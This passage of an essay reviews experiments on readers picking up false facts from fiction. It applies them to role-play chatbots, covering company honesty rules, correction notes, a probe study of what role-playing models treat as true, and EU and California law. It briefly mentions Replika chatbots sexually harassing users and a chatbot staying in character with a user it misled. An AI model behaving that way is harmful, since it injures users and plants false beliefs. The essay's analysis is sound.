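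*Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* describes an experiment on news headlines in which corrections that reminded people of the false headline were the most effective at reducing belief in it. These reminders also helped people remember later that the headline had been corrected, and people who remembered this were less likely to believe it. Repetition makes statements seem truer, so a correction that mentions the Atlantic again might strengthen the association between "Atlantic" and "largest ocean", but the experiment is evidence against this concern.

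People read headlines to learn what happened, and a correction helps them do that. In fiction, a correction that interrupts a storm at sea might annoy a reader who only wants to know whether the ship survives. Still, remembering the correction probably matters in fiction too. If the user forgets it but remembers what the captain said, the correction no longer helps.

The main limitation of specific warnings is that someone has to know about the error before the reader sees it. An editor can annotate a novel once for all its readers, but when a chatbot makes up a scene for one person, nobody has read it in advance.

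### More time and red type

Giving readers more time to find errors for themselves may not help. In a later study by the *Learning errors from fiction* team, participants repeated more of the errors on the quiz when the researchers slowed down the presentation of the stories. The opposite seemed likely, especially if Gilbert was right that rejecting a statement takes extra effort.

This result surprised the researchers because slowing the presentation usually reduces other memory errors. When people study a list of words, extra time often helps them notice that a word they seem to remember was never on it. A person who reads the captain's remark slowly has more time to doubt it but also more time to learn it, and people seem to have used the time to learn it. Together with the failure of the easier stories, this suggests that readers accept errors because they never start checking, rather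 than because they are too busy to check.

Perhaps readers don't know where to look, since only a few of the hundreds of sentences in a story make claims about the real world. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) used stories that contained both correct and misleading information, some of it familiar and some obscure. They printed some of the phrases that needed checking in red, so that readers only had to judge whether those phrases were right.

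Printing planted errors in red backfired, because readers were then more likely to give them as answers, even when the errors contradicted well-known facts. Eslick and colleagues conclude that readers find the claims but fail to evaluate them.

Red type probably makes people look harder at "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean", so they remember it better. If they don't also ask whether it is true, the red type only strengthens their memory of a false statement. The letter-filling task that Fazio and colleagues used seems to have increased carry-over in the same way. Readers may also take colored type as a sign that they should learn the statement, because textbooks usually use it that way.

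Red type showed readers which phrases to check but, unlike a specific warning, left them to work out whether the phrases were right. The result suggests that a vague signal attached to a particular sentence, such as a colored underline meaning "check this", could be worse than no signal at all. It doesn't mean that pointing out errors is always harmful.

### Prompts to think about accuracy

Accuracy prompts are meant to get people to evaluate claims, usually by asking them to rate how true each one is. Most of the research uses isolated statements instead of stories.

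In the experiment with 81 statements, half of the participants rated how interesting each statement was and the other half rated how accurate it was. On questions about well-known facts, the interest group repeated 15% of the false statements and the accuracy group repeated 8%. The accuracy group also answered 78% of these questions correctly, compared with 65% for the interest group. Its score was close to the 82% it reached after reading only an unrelated statement, so rating accuracy had removed most of the damage. Caution alone would have led people to leave more questions blank, and would not have raised the number of right answers.

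For lesser-known facts, such as where the US Naval Academy is, the prompt made no reliable difference. The accuracy group repeated 19% of the errors about these facts and the interest group 24%. This makes sense if the prompt works by getting people to use what they know, because it can't help someone who doesn't know the fact.

Salovich also describes an experiment by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) on the illusory truth effect. Participants first rated general-knowledge statements for either interest or accuracy. Those who rated interest later judged the repeated statements truer than new ones. Rating accuracy prevented this when the statements were well known to be false. The benefit was still there two days later, which is unusually good evidence that it lasts, because most experiments on remedies test people within minutes.

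These two results help explain why prior knowledge so often fails to protect readers. Readers may not consult what they know. If something makes them do so when they read the captain's mistake, their knowledge protects them fairly well.

In another experiment, Salovich and colleagues tested whether people need to rate every statement for accuracy, which would be tedious. Of the 224 participants, one group rated only accuracy, another rated only interest, and a third rated a random half of the statements for accuracy and the rest for interest. The mixed group did about as well as the accuracy group, and no worse on the statements they had rated for interest. Occasional prompts seem to have kept them thinking about accuracy throughout.

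Salovich and Rapp then looked for ways to produce this state of mind without asking about accuracy. In one experiment, 232 students rated 40 statements for interest and answered questions about them. The researchers then told some students that false information had influenced them more than the average person, and told others that it had influenced them less. They assigned this feedback at random. A third group got no feedback, and everyone then did a second round with new statements.

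In a separate experiment with 157 students, both groups learned that some of the statements were false, but only one group read a further sentence: "This task will measure how much your answers are influenced by the false information". The table shows how often people repeated errors in these experiments.

| Prompt | Well-known facts: without prompt | Well-known facts: with prompt | Lesser-known facts: without prompt | Lesser-known facts: with prompt |
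|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate accuracy every time | 16% | 7% | 21% | 18% |
| Rate accuracy half of the time | 16% | 8% | 21% | 19% |
| "This task will measure..." | 18% | 10% | 24% | 22% |
| Told they were influenced more than average | 27% | 17% | 39% | 26% |
| Told they were influenced less than average | 27% | 16% | 39% | 34% |

On well-known facts, the flattering feedback worked about as well as the unflattering feedback, even though it could have made people complacent. On lesser-known facts, only the unflattering feedback clearly helped. Being told anything about their own susceptibility seems to have made people more careful. In an earlier experiment, Salovich and Rapp found a similar benefit from asking people to recall a time when false information had influenced them.

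A single extra sentence helped, although general warnings often fail. This may be because the sentence was about the readers themselves, whereas a general warning is about the text and is easy to acknowledge and forget. Most people think they are good at spotting falsehoods, so they may assume that a warning about errors in a story is meant for other readers. The students also knew that someone would score them, and the effect might be much smaller for people reading alone at home without that incentive.

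Fazio, in *Preventing belief in misinformation*, describes an even lighter prompt, which is to phrase headlines as questions. Calvillo and Harris found that reading a false headline in this form did not make people more likely to believe the claim later. Reading some headlines as questions also weakened the effect of repetition on other headlines phrased as statements. But Fazio leaves open how long these benefits last, and whether people can learn to evaluate claims by habit or will always need reminders.

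Research on sharing headlines gives some reason for caution about very brief accuracy prompts. In one study, people who rated the accuracy of a single headline were later less willing to share false ones. Roozenbeek and colleagues failed to replicate a similar result in 2021. They concluded that if the effect exists, it is probably about half as large as earlier studies reported and fades with time. These studies also measured willingness to share headlines rather than belief in them.

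Abendroth and Richter found that people's existing beliefs can mislead them even when they are asked directly about accuracy. An accuracy prompt would probably help a user judge the captain's claims about geography, but it might do little if his claims agreed with the user's politics.

The larger uncertainty is whether warnings, labels and accuracy prompts work within a story. Salovich and colleagues' participants read one statement at a time and only had to rate it. A role-player also has to decide what to say to another character, and may stop thinking about accuracy once the prompt is gone.

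### Marking and correcting errors

The remedies that demand the most effort from readers do reduce the false beliefs they take from fiction. In the third experiment of *Learning errors from fiction*, participants pressed a key each time they noticed an error in a story. They later repeated fewer of the errors but still repeated some, partly because readers miss many of them. Dreyer reports that participants also repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed.

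The later study that slowed the stories down also asked some participants to mark whether each sentence contained an error, and this again reduced carry-over. Having to judge each sentence helped readers more than extra time did. Marsh and Fazio concluded that readers don't check fiction for truth unless something keeps reminding them to.

Rapp and colleagues went further by asking readers to correct the errors. They used a version of the kidnapping story with eight false claims, such as that seat belts don't save lives, and eight true ones. They had checked beforehand that about nine in ten similar students knew the truth about these topics. After reading, participants judged statements true or false.

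Among 28 students who only read a story with true and false claims, 29% of judgments were wrong after false claims and 15% after true ones. Another 28 were given a pencil and told to correct anything inaccurate as they read. Their error rates were 18% and 14%, so correcting the story reduced the gap between the two rates from about 15 percentage points to 4. On average, they corrected only about half of the false claims.

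The next experiment compared three randomly assigned groups of 32. One group read the story, one highlighted errors without changing them, and one corrected the errors. Rapp and colleagues also removed the characters' arguments for the claims, in case these had persuaded people.

| Task | Wrong judgments after true claims | Wrong judgments after false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 9.4% | 19.5% |
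| Highlight errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Correct errors | 10.2% | 8.6% |

False claims in the story were no more damaging than true ones for people who highlighted or corrected errors. Correcting took about 24 minutes, compared with 20 for reading, but the benefit remained after the researchers accounted for the extra time.

Highlighting helped when readers marked the errors themselves, but it backfired in the experiment with red type, where the highlighting was done for them. To mark an error, readers must first decide that it is one, which usually requires thinking of the truth. They can read past a phrase in red without doing this.

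The benefit also depended on catching the particular error, and looking for errors gave no visible protection against the ones people missed. People who corrected the story went on to misjudge 4% of the statements whose errors they had marked and 27% of those whose errors they had missed. Among people who highlighted errors, the figures were 2% and 23%.

These last comparisons exaggerate the effect of marking, because people probably marked the errors they knew most about and would have judged those statements well anyway. The comparison between the three groups doesn't have this weakness, because people were randomly assigned to the tasks. But the experiment was fairly small and used very familiar facts, and it provides little evidence about claims that readers can't check.

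Rapp and colleagues offer an explanation that fits most of the results on remedies. A person who reads that the Atlantic is the largest ocean forms a memory linking the two, and later recalls it when answering the quiz question. A remedy works if it makes the reader think of the Pacific while reading, so that the correction becomes part of the same memory. General warnings, extra time and red type allow this but don't require it. The explanation fits less well with the finding that studying the right answers a few minutes beforehand protects readers, unless the fresh knowledge makes them notice the error and silently correct it.

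If the explanation is right, a user who corrects the captain by replying "Surely the Pacific, sir" should be well protected, because the reply puts the right answer beside the wrong one, much as correcting the story in pencil does. But the user has to notice the mistake first, and Rapp's readers missed many errors that they were specifically told to find.

### Comparing the remedies

The prompts and checking tasks that worked all lead people to ask whether a claim is true while they are reading it. More demanding remedies tend to work better, but effort alone doesn't explain the results. Reading slowly takes effort and made things worse, while a single sentence about being measured helped.

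Unlike the other measures, specific warnings include the correct answer, so they can help people who don't know it. In principle, this makes them the best option for obscure facts, where accuracy prompts help least. But they are also the hardest to provide when a chatbot is making up the story as it goes along.

None of the experiments in the table tested a remedy on role-play with an AI. The ones on AI content used images and videos, and the ones on fiction used printed stories.

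| Remedy | Effect | What the reader has to do | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | No reduction in repeated errors | Read a notice | Printed fiction |
| "AI-generated" label | Slightly less belief | Read a label | Misleading AI images in social media posts |
| Specific warning | Much less influence, but not none | Read the warning and remember it | Deepfake videos |
| Slower presentation | More repeated errors | Spend longer reading | Printed fiction |
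| Red type | More repeated errors | Judge the red phrases | Printed fiction |
| Accuracy ratings | About half as many repeated errors on well-known facts, little change on others | Rate all or some of the claims | Isolated statements |
| Marking or correcting errors | Fewer errors, and little or no remaining effect of false claims in the best case | Check the whole story | Printed fiction |

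## What makers of creative and role-play AI can do

Most of these remedies rely on the reader and don't change the story. A company that makes a chatbot can change the story, because it influences what the captain says. So far, company rules on fiction have mostly dealt with whether the chatbot is lying and whether the content is dangerous. They do much less for a user who picks up a false belief from a harmless scene.

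### Company rules on honesty in fiction

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave. Under its honesty rules, Claude should never try to give a user a false impression of the world, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements. But these rules cover only sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. An assertion is performative if both sides know it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. A character's lines are performative, so Claude isn't lying when it says false things in a role the user asked it to play.

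Under these rules, a captain played by Claude may call the Atlantic the largest ocean. If the user steps out of the story and asks which ocean is largest, Claude's reply is a sincere assertion, so the honesty rules apply again.

Anthropic takes a similar view of answers given within an obvious framework. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, partly because the user can always ask about that. This reasoning applies less well to the captain's remark, because most people know that tarot is disputed, but nothing in the remark would lead them to ask about oceans.

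OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its February 2025 version told the assistant not to mislead users by default but let explicit instructions override this, which similarly allows characters to say false things. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe several later changes. In October 2025, the company added guidance on responding to ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing them. In December 2025, it told the assistant to refuse sexualized or violent immersive role-play with teenagers. An update on August 18, 2026 clarified how the assistant should handle false premises. That could help a user whose own character wrongly boasts that the Atlantic is the widest ocean on earth, if OpenAI applies the guidance inside a story.

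Documents like these show what a company intends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, so we can't use the Spec to judge how accurate ChatGPT is when it plays a sea captain.

Even people with strict standards of honesty usually make an exception for fiction. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, treats honesty as a nearly absolute rule but still allows false statements when playing a character, or in a game such as Diplomacy, where players expect lies.

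Under the exception, a fictional remark can be honest and still leave the listener with a false belief. Anthropic defines deception as attempting to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The captain's remark isn't deception, because nobody is trying to mislead the user about oceans. But the user agreed only to hear an invented captain talk, and probably wouldn't agree to be left believing something false about oceans.

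Other parts of the constitution could help close this gap. Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what someone requests. The user asked for a captain but not for his mistake about the Atlantic, so the mistake is arguably uninstructed, though Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion itself.

The constitution also suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing a reply that works as a policy for all of them. If the captain's remark affected 1,000 people as much as a planted error affected the 72 undergraduates, about 320 more of them would write "the Atlantic" in a quiz soon afterwards than if he had named no ocean. Anthropic applies this exercise to risky requests, such as questions about mixing household chemicals. A mistake about an ocean is far less serious than that, though a mistake about scurvy might not be.

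### The notice in the text box

Character.AI's notice that "everything Characters say is made up" is a general warning. Unlike the warnings that failed with printed stories, it appears where users type, which has the advantage of reminding them repeatedly.

The notice reminds users that the captain is invented, which they already know, but not to check what he says about the sea. Users who find he is usually right also have a good reason to ignore it. The wording "Characters can be wrong about real places, history and health" would be more accurate and more useful. Character.AI could show each wording to a random half of its users and quiz them later. Given the record of general warnings, the improvement would probably be small.

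Voinea and colleagues treat the notice as one way to remind users that a chatbot is fictional, and recommend more systematic reminders suited to the context. Such a reminder might appear when a character starts talking about medicine.

### Keeping incidental facts true

The simplest way to prevent a mistake like the captain's is to keep real-world facts accurate unless the story needs them to be false. A company could instruct or train its model to do this, so that the captain would long for the Pacific.

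This is the most promising option because it works for users who wouldn't spot an error, don't know the right answer and never read notices. It also makes use of people's habit of learning true facts from stories.

Keeping the facts accurate doesn't harm the captain's scene, since the plot doesn't depend on which ocean he wants to cross. But it would do a lot of harm if the model applied it everywhere, because a naval surgeon in 1740 shouldn't know about vitamin C, and a braggart has to get things wrong. A sensible rule would allow an error if the user requests it, the plot depends on it, or the character would have believed it.

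Some errors would still get through. The model can't correct an error if its own information is wrong. If it checks its story sentence by sentence, it might also miss what an episode implies. For example, if the captain's brother catches scurvy from a shipmate, the episode implies that scurvy is contagious.

A company that tells its model to keep real-world facts accurate in fiction could test much of the instruction's effect without misleading anyone. It could have the model write several hundred scenes with the instruction and several hundred without it, then ask fact-checkers to count the false claims. Readers who don't know which scenes used the instruction could rate the writing. Some scenes should need a character to be wrong, to see whether the model spoils them by making everyone well informed. A quiz would then show whether readers of the more accurate scenes make fewer factual mistakes.

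### Adding a note after the scene

When the story needs the captain to be wrong, the chatbot could add a correction afterwards: "The largest ocean is the Pacific, not the Atlantic as the captain believes." Historical novelists often make similar corrections in an author's note.

Research on specific warnings and on corrected headlines supports using a note that names the error and gives the right answer. But if a correction has to reach readers while they are reading the error, as Rapp and colleagues suggest, a note at the end of a long scene comes too late. A note soon after the captain's remark should work better, though it would be more annoying.

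A note about factual accuracy interrupts very little at the end of a finished story. Role-play is harder, because it may have no chapters or ending where a note could go. The chatbot could save its notes until the user leaves or changes the subject, but by then the user may have forgotten what a character said.

A note might also do harm if people assume that everything it doesn't mention is true. To test this, researchers could plant two errors in a scene and correct only one. If people who saw the note repeated the uncorrected error more often than people who saw no note, the note would have given them false confidence. The quiz should come at least two weeks later, because a correction only helps while people remember it.

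### Stepping out of character

Suppose the user replies to the captain, "Great, I'll put that in my geography homework." The chatbot could drop the role for a sentence, explain that the Pacific is larger, and offer to go on with the voyage. This follows from Anthropic's distinction between performative and sincere assertions, because the user has started treating the captain's claim as sincere.

The evidence that chatbots can reliably drop a persona is anecdotal and mixed. Bing dropped its persona in a conversation with Kevin Roose, but the chatbot Lawrence stayed in character with Allan Brooks.

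A chatbot that interrupts only when someone seems to be relying on a claim from the story disrupts the fiction little, but it would miss most of the false beliefs that users carry over. If a user comes away believing that the Atlantic is the largest ocean and never mentions it, the chatbot has no sign that a correction is needed.

The chatbot would also misread some users. If a user playing the first mate writes "I'll tell the whole crew", that is probably part of the story. Companies could collect role-plays and ask the users which of their lines they meant sincerely. They could then count how often the chatbot interrupted users who were only playing and how often it missed a real misunderstanding.

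Needless interruptions are more acceptable when a false belief could endanger the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment that users of products such as ChatGPT should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. That is a good reason to break character when a user seems about to try a fictional captain's remedy for scurvy, but a much weaker one when the user is only wrong about an ocean.

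### Who says the false thing

The captain's mistake is persuasive partly because people expect captains to know about oceans. A company could avoid giving false statements to characters who seem to be experts on the subject. For example, a cabin boy who has never left Bristol could make the remark instead, or the scene could open by describing the captain as bad at geography.

The experiments with Wanda suggest that this would help somewhat, especially if the user learns of the speaker's ignorance in advance.

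This option limits the fiction more than the others do. Quack doctors and confident fools make good characters because they sound authoritative, and in role-play the user usually chooses the persona. Letting another character disagree would be less restrictive. If a ship's captain names the wrong ocean as the largest, the first mate can mutter that the Pacific is bigger. The right answer then appears next to the wrong one, and the captain can stay as pompous as the user likes.

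Researchers could have three characters say the same false sentence: a captain, a cabin boy, and a captain whose mate contradicts him. They could then compare participants' quiz answers. They should test true sentences too, because some of Houts's participants learned less from narrators who had said absurd things.

### Can a model tell when its character is wrong?

A chatbot can add a note or step out of character only if it can tell that the captain made a mistake. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied a related question in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures such as Darwin and five were typical people of a period. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", a substance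 that physicists once thought filled space.

The researchers tested whether playing a role changed what a model treats as true. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, and scaled the results so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1.

Describing the character to a model, or training it on 300 answers in the character's voice, produced convincing role-play but hardly changed the probe scores. In the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, this training moved the scores for false beliefs from the character's period only 0.05 toward the true end. The personas also gave up these beliefs easily. When the researchers wrote a false belief into the persona's side of the conversation and then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the trained personas defended it 14% of the time,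 compared with 65% for true statements from their period. They often backed down while staying in character.

A model that plays a mistaken captain probably still has information that could help it identify his mistake. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test whether a model can use that information to warn a user. Developers could easily test this by having a model finish a role-play, leave the role and list every false claim its character made, then comparing that list with one from human fact-checkers.

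The model's list will probably be incomplete. Training had little effect on the probe's scores for false period beliefs, yet these still averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true ones. The false beliefs were evidently hard for the probe to classify from the start, perhaps because they sound plausible. If models have the same difficulty, they will miss the kind of error that readers are most likely to carry over into their real beliefs. As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may also measure how likely or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether it is true.

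Asking the captain "Are you sure?" isn't a reliable check either. The trained personas failed to defend about a third of their true statements, so a captain who backs down may have been right.

More thorough training could make the problem worse. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a method called Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written description of a character's worldview and then on the model's own reflections in that role. Personas made this way defended 62% of their false beliefs, and the probe scores moved by about 0.12. They also denied true modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A company that trains a character this way shouldn't rely on the character to correct itself. It could have a separate model that isn't playing a role check the scene.

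Repeated checks by the same model won't catch a mistake that it would also make outside the story. Catching such a mistake requires a better-informed model or a search of reliable sources.

### Freedom, immersion and choice

Writers have good reasons to resist some of these measures. An author who asks for an ignorant captain needs him to stay ignorant, and a tool that kept correcting his geography would be useless. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* commits the company to letting people create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions", and a ban on false statements in fiction would be such a restriction. But keeping incidental facts accurate by default, such as the year of a battle, doesn't limit what authors can ask for, and most historical novelists would want it.

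Many users also come to role-play for immersion, and correcting their geography in the middle of a storm scene would ruin it. This is a serious objection to live corrections on trivial subjects. It applies only weakly to notes that appear after the scene, and not at all to facts the chatbot gets right in the first place.

Adults might reasonably say that the risk is theirs to take. Novelists don't have to print corrections, and someone who wants an uninterrupted role-play set at sea can decide to accept a few wrong facts. Anthropic lists respect for people's choices within their own lives among the values Claude has to weigh. Companies could respect this choice by letting adults turn off notes and interruptions. Users would make a better-informed choice if they understood that knowing a story is invented does little to protect them from believing its errors, which most people wouldn't guess.

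Warnings can also reduce trust in true information. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed some participants a real video of John Carter's confession instead of the deepfake. A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered these participants' average rating of his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49. The same warning made the deepfake less persuasive too, but it made no detectable difference to whether people who saw the deepfake thought it was fake.

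In role-play, the equivalent would be a user who doubts the captain's correct warning against drinking salt water. That is a good argument against covering role-play with general notices, but not against correcting a particular mistake.

### How much companies owe their users

Voinea and colleagues argue that AI companies are morally responsible for some of the harm their chatbots do, even when nobody intended the harm or could have predicted the particular reply. They start from an ordinary duty of care, under which people should take reasonable steps to prevent harm that a prudent person could foresee.

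How much responsibility makers have depends on what they can foresee and control. After Goethe published his novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of suicides among young men. Goethe could publish a revised edition, but he couldn't control the copies people already owned or how they read them. Makers of online games can watch how players behave and change the rules. AI companies can monitor individual conversations and alter the chatbot at any time, as Replika's makers did after its chatbots sexually harassed users. Voinea and colleagues conclude that these companies have more responsibility than novelists, and that designs that blur fiction and reality add to it.

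The argument mainly concerns self-harm and violence, and needs some adjusting for factual errors. Such errors are foreseeable, given decades of experiments on printed stories. Control is more complicated because a company can't check every fact in millions of improvised scenes, as a novelist can before publication, but it can reduce the error rate in all future scenes at once. The size of the harm matters too, so a reasonable duty of care would require much more effort on false claims about medicines than about oceans.

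Several of their recommendations would do little for the user talking with the captain. This user already knows the chatbot is fictional, so periodic reminders would add little. Reducing first-person language might make a general assistant seem less human, but a chatbot can hardly play a captain without saying "I".

Other recommendations are more useful here. Companies could extend adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, to look for characters who give convincing but false medical advice. Monitoring could reveal mistakes that recur in many users' stories, and outside auditors could check whether the company fixed them. Voinea and colleagues also want users to have access to their past interactions, which would let someone who half-remembers a fact about the Atlantic trace it back to the captain.

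They argue that a company should delay or withdraw a chatbot that keeps causing grave harm. Ordinary factual errors in fiction seem unlikely to justify that, but a popular character who kept recommending a dangerous treatment might.

### What the law requires

The law requires much less than this. Under the European Union's AI Act, people who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky cite this duty as an example of lawmakers' reliance on transparency. Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works only have to disclose that the work contains artificial content, and can do so in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of it.

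The Act's definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio and video, so it excludes a written role-play with the captain. A separate provision requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties.

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must take measures to keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors.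 The law exempts some video-game characters that can talk only about the game.

These rules require companies to disclose when something is artificial, but not when it is wrong. A company could comply fully with both laws on this point by telling a teenager every three hours that the captain is an AI, without ever mentioning that the Pacific is larger than the Atlantic.
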